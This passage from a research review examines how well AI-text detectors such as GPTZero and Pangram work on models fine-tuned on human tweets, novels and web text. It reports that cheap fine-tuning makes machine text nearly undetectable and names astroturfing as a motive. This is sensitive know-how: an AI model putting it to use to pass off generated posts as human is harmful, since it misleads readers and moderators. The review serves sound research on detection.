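| RADAR (trained classifier) | GPT-4, 0.971 | Mistral, 0.597 | 0.374 | 0.017 |
| RoBERTa (trained on ChatGPT) | Mistral Chat, 0.943 | MPT, 0.321 | 0.622 | 0.705 |

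For eight of the nine detectors, the choice of generator made more difference than the worst attack. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because it sets the highest and lowest scores from 22 small groups, averaging about 33 texts each, against attack losses averaged over all the generators. The low scores are still striking. Binoculars, which separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, did worse than chance on MPT's.

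Every worst case involved sampling, and most involved older base models such as MPT and the original Mistral, although Lastde, another likelihood-based detector, did worst on GPT-4. Shill and Nandi point out that a study limited to chat models would probably never include the generators on which its detector fails.

The last row of the table is the most informative about modified models. All the machine text in this classifier's training data came from ChatGPT. The classifier still did very well on another company's chat model, but it did worse than guessing on a base model. This pattern would be expected if the classifier detects assistant style. The two tests also used different methods of choosing tokens, so style may not explain the whole gap.

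Shill and Nandi found that, for some detectors, text length can matter as much as which model generated the text. When they cut texts to 50 words, the length of many forum posts, Fast-DetectGPT's recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 72% to 32%, while Binoculars' held steady. RADAR's recall rose from 24% to 74% because it flagged most short texts regardless of who wrote them, including 61% of the 50-word human texts.

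### Commercial detectors

The best commercial detectors do much better than most of the academic ones. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of these commercial detectors and an older open-source classifier based on RoBERTa and trained on GPT-2's output. The researchers, both at the University of Chicago, declare no financial or personal conflicts of interest.

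They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every one. Average lengths ran from about 80 words for Amazon reviews to roughly 1,000 for excerpts from novels. These are the error rates when every detector flags texts that score 0.5 or more:

| Detector | Human texts flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Opus 4 missed | Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini missed |
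|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| RoBERTa (trained on GPT-2) | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Pangram's results are excellent, and GPTZero's are close. The older RoBERTa classifier's results suggest that detectors can become outdated. It missed little AI text only because it flagged almost all text as AI-generated, and its AUROC was often near 0.5, the level of random guessing.

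Jabarian and Imas also report lower error rates from using the test texts to choose the best threshold for each detector and genre. With those thresholds, OriginalityAI missed at most 4.4% of Opus 4's texts in any genre, compared with 37.3% overall at the fixed threshold. OriginalityAI still scored most of Opus 4's texts above the human ones, but it scored many of them below 0.5. Someone trying to detect a private model's text has no labelled samples for adjusting a threshold, so the fixed-threshold results are the relevant comparison.

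Vendors' own tests show even lower error rates. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 3.3*, the notes for a version released in May 2026, that the detector wrongly flagged 0.02% of about 63,000 human academic texts and 0.49% of poems. It missed 0.23% of AI-written creative texts, 1.5% of a random sample from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and 0.93% of almost 67,000 texts from RAID. The notes do not identify which of the company's own test sets came from the same sources as its training data.

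RAID contains the base-model texts on which Binoculars failed. A random sample would include many of them, so Pangram must catch most of them to reach its RAID figure. This means that other detectors can distinguish these texts from human writing even though Binoculars cannot. But RAID has been public since 2024, and Masrour and colleagues caution that developers can easily train on a benchmark once it is released.

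The company GPTZero makes similar claims for its detector. The paper *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results on the most recent models against both open and commercial competitors. On its web page *AI Detection*, the company says new models are often easy to detect without updating the detector. It also complains, fairly, that researchers treat detectors as fixed even though developers keep releasing new versions of them.

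Vendors update commercial detectors often, which makes it harder to treat their results as evidence that detectors work on models they were not trained on. Vendors can collect text from a new model as soon as it comes out, and by August 2025 they may have done so for all four models in Jabarian and Imas's test. Pangram lists higher recall on Claude 4.7 and on GPT-5.4 and later among the improvements in version 3.3, so the previous version presumably missed more of their text. Vendors cannot make such an update for a model that exists only on a user's own computer.

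### What a good average says about modified models

The generators in these benchmarks were released by companies or research groups, and most are instruction-tuned. The same is true of the models that Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) used for a newer benchmark of texts that people wrote together with AI (*'Your AI Text is not Mine'*). Those models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and three open-weight models.

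Of the seven generators that Xia and colleagues used, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is the closest to a modified model. DeepSeek made it by retraining a Llama model on answers from its own R1. Xia and colleagues do not single it out as difficult to detect; the difficult one was Llama 3.3 70B, as Meta released it. The result is some reassurance about models that users fine-tune on AI-written answers, although a company made this one. It is hardly a test of training on human posts, because a model trained on another assistant's answers is still an assistant.

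A benchmark can include many texts but cover few models. Jabarian and Imas used 7,968 AI passages, enough to measure error rates precisely for four models, but for predicting how a detector will perform on a fifth model, the sample size is four. If they had picked those four at random from all the models in use, and a detector had worked on every one, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with the detector failing on as many as 53% of models. They chose well-known assistants from three companies rather than a random sample.

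An average across models can also hide a failure on one of them. If a detector catches 98% of the text from each of ten assistants but 20% from one retrained model, its average recall across all eleven is 91%.

Detectors trained on some assistants may work well on others because they respond either to something that all language models do or to the style that assistants acquire when companies train them to be clear, polite and helpful. Either would explain high scores on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but if the second explanation is right, detectors should do worse on a model that has lost the assistant style. The poor results on RAID's base models favour the second explanation, as do experiments that compare versions of a single model before and after assistant training. Pangram's low miss rate on RAID shows that a classifier can also detect text from base models, at least if its developers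 have examples of it.

The benchmarks are therefore good evidence that detectors will work on a quantized copy of Llama or a merge of two assistants, since both should still write like assistants. They are much weaker evidence that detectors will work on the gardener's model, because its training was meant to replace that way of writing.

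## Experiments with models fine-tuned on human posts and novels

In 2025 several research groups built models much like the gardener's and ran detectors on the output. In the most thorough experiment, reported in *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned four language models on tweets by ordinary people and compared their output with that of the unmodified models. All three work at the National Research Council of Canada, and the country's defence department funded the project.

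They had in mind someone running an astroturfing campaign, which uses masses of fake posts to make an opinion look popular. This person wants posts that sound like Twitter and keeps the model private, but takes no further steps to avoid detection. Apart from the motive, that describes the gardener too. (Training a model specifically to fool detectors is a separate problem, and Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, showed that it works.)

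### How the tweet experiment worked

The human texts were 11,000 tweets, 1,000 on each of eleven contentious topics such as abortion, Brexit, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. All were posted before March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so few if any are machine-written.

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each human tweet. Each model then wrote a casual tweet from the summary without seeing the original, so the human and machine tweets covered the same subjects.

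Dawkins and colleagues made two fine-tuned versions of each model, one from 800 tweets and one from 2,000. The tweets were from 2019, covered random subjects and did not overlap with the 11,000, so the models learned mainly how people tweet rather than what they say about the eleven topics. The cheapest version, the small Llama with 800 tweets, took ten minutes to train and cost 3 cents. The most expensive, GPT-4o with 2,000 tweets, cost $26.

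Some of the human tweets came from collections that others had gathered by searching for hashtags. Every human tweet about feminism, for example, contained at least one of five hashtags, so a classifier could have learned to just look for those. The researchers therefore kept a tweet from these collections only if its machine-written partner also met the search condition. They also deleted links and @name mentions from both the human and machine-written tweets, because the fine-tuned models wrote unconvincing ones and a user could add them separately.

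Fine-tuning brought the models' style much closer to people's. When a random tweet by the unmodified GPT-4o was compared with a random human one, the chance that GPT-4o's had more emojis, minus the chance that it had fewer, was 0.92. After fine-tuning on 2,000 tweets, the difference was 0.05. GPT-4o's average tweet shrank from about 210 characters to 150, compared with 140 for people. The fine-tuned models swore about as often as people did, in roughly one tweet in thirty, although their training tweets had been mild enough to pass OpenAI's moderation filter. Fine-tuning overcorrected GPT-4o's use of hashtags, from more than people used to fewer.

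### Ready-made detectors

The table gives accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine tweets, so random guessing would score 50%. The fine-tuned versions shown here were trained on 2,000 tweets. The last column gives results for a classifier that the researchers trained on tweets from the same model they were testing.

| Generator | GPTZero | Binoculars | Classifier trained on this generator |
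|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82.2% | 64.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 49.8% | 51.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.2% | 73.7% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 49.9% | 56.5% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.1% | 68.2% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 49.9% | 51.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 56.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 49.4% | 49.9% | 71.6% |

GPTZero's accuracy on GPT-4o fell from 94.5% to 49.4% after the model was fine-tuned. GPTZero must have flagged almost nothing, although flagging everything would also give an accuracy near 50%. Its 97.1% accuracy on the unmodified GPT-4o mini means it flagged fewer than 6% of the human tweets in that test. If it flagged a similar share of the human tweets paired with the fine-tuned GPT-4o, it caught at most about 5% of the machine-written tweets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human tweets, the share of GPT-4o tweets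 it caught fell from 86% to 0.5%.

The open detectors were much less accurate even before fine-tuning. At its inventors' recommended threshold, Binoculars correctly classified only 56.9% of tweets when the machine-written ones came from the unmodified GPT-4o. Two older RoBERTa classifiers scored 55.1% and 38.0%. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned, all three detectors scored within two percentage points of random guessing, which was an improvement for the second RoBERTa classifier. These detectors are of little use for measuring the harm that fine-tuning does, because they had already failed on the unmodified model.

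Short length is probably a large part of the reason. A 140-character tweet has about 25 words, and Shill and Nandi found that Fast-DetectGPT's recall collapsed at about 50 words.

GPTZero also had trouble with some tweets from unmodified models. When Dawkins and colleagues showed GPT-4o a human tweet and asked for ten variations on it, GPTZero's accuracy was 62.3%. A variation on such a short text probably keeps much of the original author's wording. The fine-tuned models were even better at passing for human, although they had only the summary to work from.

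### The signal that GPTZero missed

The last column of the table shows whether the fine-tuned models' tweets still differed from people's. To get those figures, Dawkins and colleagues took one of OpenAI's old RoBERTa classifiers and trained it further on thousands of tweets from each generator. The figures are a good measure of the tweets' intrinsic detectability.

On the fine-tuned GPT-4o, this classifier was right 71.6% of the time. Since no detector's accuracy on balanced data can exceed ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text,

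$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 2 \times 0.716 - 1 = 0.43.$$

So the generated tweets still differed substantially from people's, but GPTZero did not use the difference. The test set had about 2,400 tweets, so the 0.43 could be off by about 0.04 either way by chance. A better classifier might find differences that this one missed. Deleting the links and mentions also removed some differences. When they were left in, accuracy was 79.2%, which puts TV at 0.58 or more.

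Fine-tuning seems to have caused both a loss of intrinsic detectability and a loss of transfer. It cut the purpose-built classifier's lead over guessing on GPT-4o's tweets from 50 percentage points to 22, which suggests that the model's writing had become more like people's. A detector could still achieve the remaining 22-point lead if it used the right features. For Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning removed 19 points and left 30, so GPTZero's failure on that model was mostly due to a loss of transfer.

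Those 22 points would be of little use to a moderator judging single tweets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, even the purpose-built classifier detected only 13% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's tweets. Judging whole accounts is more promising. If the classifier's mistakes were independent and equally common on human and machine tweets, a majority vote over 15 tweets from one account would be right about 96% of the time. But someone would first have to collect thousands of tweets known to come from the private model.

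Most of the drop in accuracy came from the first 800 tweets. After fine-tuning on them, the purpose-built classifier's accuracy on GPT-4o fell from 99.9% to 72.3%, and the larger training set lowered it only to 71.6%. For the other three models, the larger set lowered accuracy by another two to four points. Within each company's pair, the larger model was harder to detect after fine-tuning.

People did little better than GPTZero. Dawkins and colleagues paid 250 US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to label tweets as human or AI-generated. One group, shown human tweets mixed with tweets from the unmodified GPT-4o, averaged 61.2% accuracy. The other group, shown tweets from the version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets, averaged 53.9%. Participants reported looking for formal language, correct grammar and too many emojis, which helped them identify the unmodified model's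 tweets but misled them about the fine-tuned model's.

These averages exclude 94 of the 250 participants, who had labelled at least one of two obviously AI-written test texts as human. One of these texts read "As an AI assistant, I don't have personal opinions or experiences". Some of the remaining 156 were probably not reading closely either, given how many people failed such an easy check, and practised readers might well do better.

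### Detectors built from related models

A detector builder who can't get the private model might still have a similar one, such as its unmodified parent or a sister model fine-tuned on the same tweets. Dawkins and colleagues tested both substitutes by training a classifier on each of their models and trying it on the others. In this table, the sister is the version made from the same parent with the other number of tweets. Some figures differ slightly from those above, apparently because they come from separate runs.

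| Fine-tuned generator | Trained on the generator itself | Trained on its sister | Trained on its unmodified parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 800 tweets | 86.4% | 78.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2,000 tweets | 82.4% | 74.9% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, 800 tweets | 84.1% | 76.9% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 tweets | 80.1% | 71.2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, 800 tweets | 78.6% | 70.7% | 51.0% |
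| GPT-4o mini, 2,000 tweets | 74.5% | 67.4% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o, 800 tweets | 75.1% | 66.7% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o, 2,000 tweets | 71.9% | 69.4% | 50.5% |

Classifiers trained on text from unmodified models were only 50% to 56% accurate on the fine-tuned ones, even when the training text came from the fine-tuned model's own parent. The same classifiers usually transferred well between unmodified models. One trained on Llama 3 8B was 97.8% accurate on GPT-4o, and one trained on GPT-4o was 94.4% accurate on Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning a model on 800 human tweets lowered the classifiers' accuracy nearly to chance, far more than the few points lost by switching to another company's assistant. This again suggests that they had learned to recognise assistant style.

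Sister models were a much better source of training text than parent models. Averaged over the eight generators, accuracy was 79% with training on the generator itself, 72% with training on its sister and 52% with training on its parent. Training on the sister therefore preserved about three-quarters of the advantage over guessing. These results look more hopeful than the conclusion of Dawkins and colleagues, who stress the lost accuracy and say detection isn't feasible without the exact model.

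The substitute did not need to share a base model with the targeted model. A classifier trained on the version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets was 67.0% accurate on the matching GPT-4o version, compared with 71.9% for one trained on the GPT-4o version itself. A detector builder could therefore prepare for a customer's private version of a closed model such as GPT-4o by using a cheap open-weight model. The Llama version cost 30 cents to make. Detectors trained on whole families of models rely on a similar idea.

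The test favored the classifiers, however. All the fine-tuned models were trained on the same pool of 2019 tweets and given the same kind of prompt, and each classifier was trained and tested on human tweets from the same collection. Someone building a real detector would have to guess what data the private model was trained on. Even classifiers trained on tweets from the same model they were tested on caught only 12% to 43% of the fine-tuned models' tweets at a false-positive rate of 1%.

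Likelihood-based detectors can also use a parent or sister of the fine-tuned model as the scoring model. The next table gives AUROC for Fast-DetectGPT and for average log-probability with three scoring models.

| Fine-tuned generator | Fast-DetectGPT: itself | Parent | Sister | Log-probability: itself | Parent | Sister |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 800 tweets | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
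| Llama 3.2 1B, 2,000 tweets | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, 800 tweets | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 tweets | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Dawkins and colleagues call it surprising that a sister model works no better here than the unmodified parent. This was true for Fast-DetectGPT in three of the four cases, but with plain log-probability the sister did slightly better every time. The differences between parent and sister are small with both methods, and neither model works nearly as well as the generator itself.

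Nobody outside OpenAI can run a fine-tuned GPT-4o as a scoring model, so Dawkins and colleagues tried seven substitutes in Fast-DetectGPT, including Llama models fine-tuned on the same tweets. None had an AUROC above 0.56 on text from either version of the fine-tuned GPT-4o. For closed models, other models fine-tuned on the same data helped as a source of training examples but were almost useless for scoring.

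### A partly contrary result from three platforms

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning can also make a model easier to detect. They were testing whether social scientists can use language models to simulate people online. Nine open-weight models imitated particular users by writing one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum. The researchers trained a new classifier on each model's replies, so they were measuring intrinsic detectability.

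The researchers tried to improve the imitation in steps. They first described the user in the prompt, then added ten of the user's earlier replies, then added relevant material from the user's past posts, and finally fine-tuned the models. The sample replies lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and the past posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning had no consistent effect. It tended to help instruction-tuned models pass for human, but it made some models, particularly base models, much easier to detect.

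The conflict with the Canadian results is smaller than it looks. Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned a model whose prompt already contained ten samples of the user's writing, so training had less to add. The models in the Canadian experiment wrote from only a summary. Base models also have no assistant style for training to remove. Further training can make them worse at imitating people if it teaches them to overuse a few habits, as the model in the rose example did with "muck".

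Both groups found that a classifier trained on samples from the generator does much better than chance. In Pagan and colleagues' study, accuracy was still roughly 70% to 85% with the best combination of steps, similar to the 72% to 86% for the eight fine-tuned models in the Canadian study. Average word length became the most useful clue, and the replies' toxicity remained a good one. Some of this accuracy may reflect subject matter, since Pagan and colleagues compared the machine replies with randomly chosen human messages rather than with replies to the same posts. They didn't test ready-made detectors, so their results have no bearing on GPTZero's failure.

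### Excerpts in the style of living novelists

Tweets are about the hardest texts for a detector, and failure on them might not carry over to a page of prose, which provides far more evidence. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a study of copyright, offers the best test of this. (Chakrabarty is not the Chakraborty who argued that longer samples restore detection.) The researchers mainly tested whether readers would prefer AI imitations of famous authors to imitations by trained writers, but they also ran two detectors.

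Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote 150 excerpts of up to 450 words, three in the style of each of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote another 150 from the same instructions, which included 20 passages by the imitated author and a description of that author's style. The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and used OpenAI's service to fine-tune a separate GPT-4o on each author's books. The median cost per author, including generating a novel's worth of text, was $81. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt.

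The table shows how many texts each detector flagged, counting only scores of at least 0.9 out of 1.

| Writer | Texts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained human writers | 150 | 0% | 0% |
| Unmodified models | 150 | 97% | 91% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on one author | 30 | 3% | 0% |

Pangram caught one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts and GPTZero caught none. With so small a sample, the true rates could be as high as about 17% for Pangram and 12% for GPTZero, but chance can't explain a drop from above 90%. The 0.9 threshold is a bigger concern, because Chakrabarty and colleagues chose it after looking at the scores of these same texts. They set it high to avoid false accusations. A lower threshold might have caught a few more excerpts, though they report that most of Pangram's scores are near one end of the scale or the other.

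Chakrabarty and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuned models had copied the novels, since a detector would be right to call copied text human. They found little word-for-word overlap with the originals. When a model did repeat an author's phrases, they discarded the excerpt and generated another.

Fine-tuned models sometimes make small mistakes in grammar or logic, so the researchers had an unmodified GPT-4o correct each excerpt. The detectors still missed the excerpts, even though these corrections should have restored a little assistant style and made detection easier.

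The study suggests that short length alone doesn't explain GPTZero's earlier failure. An excerpt of 450 words is many times longer than a tweet, and both detectors did very well on excerpts of that length from unmodified models. The study also found the same weakness in Pangram, which had the best overall record in Jabarian and Imas's benchmark. All the models fine-tuned on novels were versions of GPT-4o, so the problem affects closed models too.

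These detectors can work well on fiction. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that Pangram averaged 100% accuracy and GPTZero 87% on creative fiction when the generators were eight unmodified open-weight assistants.

Including human writing in the prompt did little to prevent detection of excerpts this long. Pangram still caught 97% of what the unmodified models wrote when their prompts included 20 passages by the target author. With tweets, a single human example had been enough to weaken GPTZero considerably. Evading detection on a page of prose seems to require changing the model itself.

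Fine-tuning also changed the number of clichés. The creative writing graduates and students who judged the unmodified models' excerpts tended to think less of those with higher Pangram scores, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that link. After fine-tuning, their share was indistinguishable from zero. These readers had strongly preferred the human excerpts to those of the unmodified models, but by the study's estimates, they chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt over the human one 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality. They weren't asked to identify the AI text, but readers who recognize it by its poor writing would have had fewer signs to go on.

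Unlike the Canadian researchers, Chakrabarty and colleagues did not train a classifier on the fine-tuned models' output, and their 30 texts would hardly have been enough to do so. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the imitations had become nearly indistinguishable from human prose or still contained regular patterns that neither detector had learned.

### Classic authors and reversed scores

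A related experiment on older books suggests that such habits remain, at least in open-weight models. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained three base models separately on books by seven authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They gave each model the first 30 tokens of a passage it had not trained on and had it continue the passage, up to a total of 512 tokens. They then ran seven likelihood-based detectors on the resulting texts. The table gives AUROC for four of the detectors, averaged over the seven writers.

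| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Average log-probability | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Entropy | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Lastde | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The same Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.99 on ChatGPT text in an ordinary benchmark. Here it ranked Qwen's imitations as more human than the real authors 91% of the time. Its scores still separated the two kinds of text well, but in the wrong direction, as happened on a small scale in the rose example. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.91, which requires a TV of at least 0.58 under the ceiling that Sadasivan and colleagues proved.

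Reversing the detector's labels would not help in practice, because it would then label ChatGPT's text as human. Someone would have to know which kind of model had written the text before deciding whether to reverse the label.

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to how varied the text is. A model trained on one author can produce less coherent and more varied text than the author does, and most of these detectors treat variety as a sign of human writing. In their tests, classifiers trained on this kind of text did better. They performed well on similar text, but the improvement carried over to other text only to a limited extent.

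The choice of Austen and Dickens probably exaggerates the reversal. Their novels are all over the web, so they are likely to appear many times in any scoring model's training data, making the real passages unusually predictable. That alone would push human text towards the machine end of the scale. Posts from a gardening forum are much less likely to be familiar to a scoring model, so the reversal might be weaker or absent there. Gao and colleagues also give no scores for the same base models before the extra training, so their table doesn't show how much of the reversal that training caused.

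### How far the results carry

The tests of commercial detectors on fine-tuned models covered only English text and two model families, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. They used the versions of GPTZero and Pangram available in 2025, and both companies have updated their products since. A vendor could also fine-tune a few dozen models on human writing and add their output to its detector's training data. At the prices above, this would cost very little, and the results with sister models suggest it would help.

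All of these experiments tested the models on the same kind of writing they were trained on. Nobody had the models trained on tweets write an essay, or the models trained on novels answer a question. A fine-tuned model may return to its original style when it writes something different, and a detector might catch it there. The detection failures that Dawkins and Chakrabarty's groups found should apply when the gardener's model posts about roses, but they are a much poorer guide to whether detectors would work when the gardener uses it to write a job application.

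## Comparing raw, assistant-tuned and retrained versions of one model

Training GPT-4o on tweets or novels changed many things about its writing at once, so GPTZero's and Pangram's failures on that writing don't show what the detectors had been relying on. The benchmarks suggested that detectors rely on assistant style, but the assistants and base models they compared also differed in age, size and maker. A cleaner test compares versions of one model that differ only in their training.

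### The same opening sentences, continued by different versions

In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They took 256 human-written and 256 AI-written passages from the RAID and MAGE benchmarks, mostly news, abstracts, book excerpts and encyclopedia text, and kept only the first sentence of each. Both versions of each model then continued from that sentence, and GPTZero and Pangram scored only the continuation.

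When the opening was human-written, GPTZero rated the base Llama's text 96.7% likely to be human on average, and Pangram rated it 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the averages were 30.3% and 17.1%. The gaps were similar for Qwen, and for both models when the opening was AI-written, although human-written openings made the text look slightly more human.

These are average probabilities rather than shares of texts passed as human. With an average of 98.8%, at most 6 of the 256 continuations can have had a human probability below one half. For GPTZero, the limit is about 17.

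Language models wrote all of these texts, but the detectors seem to pick up the later training that turned one version of Llama into an assistant. The two versions share an architecture, a size and the original pretraining, and they continued the same sentences. If the detectors responded to something all language models have in common, the two versions should have scored about the same.

Pangram gave the instruction-tuned model's text an average 17% probability of being human-written, which is also a little odd. That is high for a detector that normally misses only a few per cent of assistants' text. An assistant probably has less room for its usual writing habits when it continues someone else's news article than when it answers a question.

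Xu and colleagues also ran a control similar to what a user might do at home. They trained the instruction-tuned models further to predict the next token on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, without using a detector in the training. Afterwards, the models' continuations had regained much of the human-likeness that instruction tuning had removed, in both model families and on both detectors. So a user doesn't need the base version, because ordinary further training of the assistant version can undo much of what makes it recognisable.

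Xu and colleagues cite research by Jindal and others that found continued pretraining makes a model considerably worse at following instructions. Someone who wants essays on demand would notice this, but the gardener, who only wants forum posts, might not. The training can also be light. In 2025 Jack Morris, whom they also cite, used a LoRA-style low-rank update to recover something like a base model from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

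The results are hard to reconcile with Pangram's miss rate of under 1% on RAID, which includes base models. Pangram had probably learned to recognize text from some older base models without this carrying over to Llama 3 or Qwen3. RAID's base models, such as MPT, are older than Llama 3 and produce clumsier text, and some of that text comes from greedy decoding, which makes it unusually predictable. Vendors can also train their detectors on RAID. Unfamiliar subjects can't explain the difference, since many of the opening sentences came from RAID.

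### Base models are detectable too

A base model's text may still be distinguishable from a person's when Pangram labels it human. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) separated the two with far simpler tools. Its classifier counts short runs of characters, words and word classes (noun, verb and so on) and combines the counts using many small decision trees. Trained and tested on text from the same base model, across a mixture of subjects, it had an AUROC of 0.93 for Llama 65B, 0.95 for GPT-J and 0.99 for OPT-30B. Newer base models may well be harder to detect.

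The classifier failed without samples. McGovern and colleagues trained it on one model at a time, tested it in two ways, and averaged the results over seven trials.

| Test text | Change in recall | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same model family, new subject | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| New model family, same subjects | −0.62 | −0.44 |

The AUROC fell by 0.44 from above 0.9, to near 0.5. The classifier's scores no longer contained much information about who had written the text, so moving the threshold wouldn't have made the classifier useful.

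The evidence that a new model family harms detection is firmer than the evidence that a new subject does not. The finding about subjects comes from the collection that later became MAGE, and other tests disagree with it. On HC3, a collection of ChatGPT answers, leaving one subject out of the training data lowered the average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, from 0.985 to 0.818. The performance of Xia and colleagues' classifiers also fell more after a change of subject than after most changes of model.

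A retrained Llama may not stay recognisable as a Llama, because a model family here means models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. McGovern and colleagues also compared Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters before and after chat training. The training visibly changed the patterns in their text without any change in architecture, and the chat versions were easier to detect.

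### Closer to human averages, yet easier to detect

The chat models in that comparison used nouns, verbs and other word classes in proportions slightly closer to people's than the base models did. This seems paradoxical, because it should on the face of it have made the chat models harder to detect.

Part of the explanation is that such proportions leave out nearly everything about how a text is written. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models use present participial clauses two to five times as often as people. GPT-4o, for example, wrote that a wrestler "dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows". A count of word classes records "evading" only as a verb, so a model could use as many verbs as people do and still be recognisable by how often it ends sentences with such clauses. Instruction-tuned models also use 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations,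 which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction" and "consumption". GPT-4o uses the passive without a named agent only half as often as people. For each of these features, the Llama base models were closer to human rates.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* reports that researchers prompted the models with extracts from genres as different as television scripts and academic articles, and that instruction-tuned models differed most from human text. Companies didn't necessarily intend to train any of these differences into their models, but people who compare chatbot answers reward some of them. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Movva and others that found a strong preference for headings, lists and bold text in preference data from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena.

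Uniformity may matter as much as the averages. Suppose nouns make up 25% of the words in people's texts on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points from one text to the next. For an invented base model the average is 21% and the standard deviation 4 points. For its chat version they are 22% and 1 point. If all three follow bell curves, the AUROC of a detector that simply counts nouns is

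$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_h-\mu_m}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_m^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\sigma$ a standard deviation, $h$ stands for human and $m$ for machine, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the base model this gives Φ(4/√20), or 0.81. For the chat model it gives Φ(3/√5), or 0.91. The chat model's average is closer to people's, but its texts are so alike that fewer of them overlap with human ones.

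Chat training seems to narrow a model's output in this way. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (a different Xu), measured what share of the word sequences in a model's output were distinct. The share was 0.42 for the original Llama 7B, 0.24 after fine-tuning on another model's answers, and 0.18 after preference training on top of that. The answers also got longer, and longer answers repeat themselves more, so the real narrowing is smaller than these figures suggest.

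In one example, the base model was asked what soil is suitable for a cactus and answered, "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus." The fine-tuned version gave a pH range and recommended compost or manure. After preference training, the model also gave advice on watering and sunlight, which the question hadn't mentioned. Answers like that are easy to recognise as AI-written, and a person on a gardening forum would be much more likely to write the base model's answer.

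### Pangram's account of its own detector

The company behind Pangram largely agrees that its detector recognises the writing habits of AI assistants. Aerts adds that the detector weighs hundreds of thousands of signals, so no single habit determines the result. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding that their classifiers still worked after they deleted the best-known mannerisms from AI text.

Pangram's paired training data also suggest this, because only a model that follows requests can reliably write a matching counterpart to a human text. A base model given such a request may well continue it with more requests. Unless Pangram also collects base-model text in some other way, the AI text in its training data will come mostly from assistant-tuned models.

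In June 2026 the company published *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026), a study of the internal workings of version 3.3.2. Masrour, Thai and Emi recorded the detector's internal activations, 5,120 numbers per layer, as it processed texts by people and by 26 models. They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on those numbers. A high probe score means that the activations already contain the relevant information in an easily readable form.

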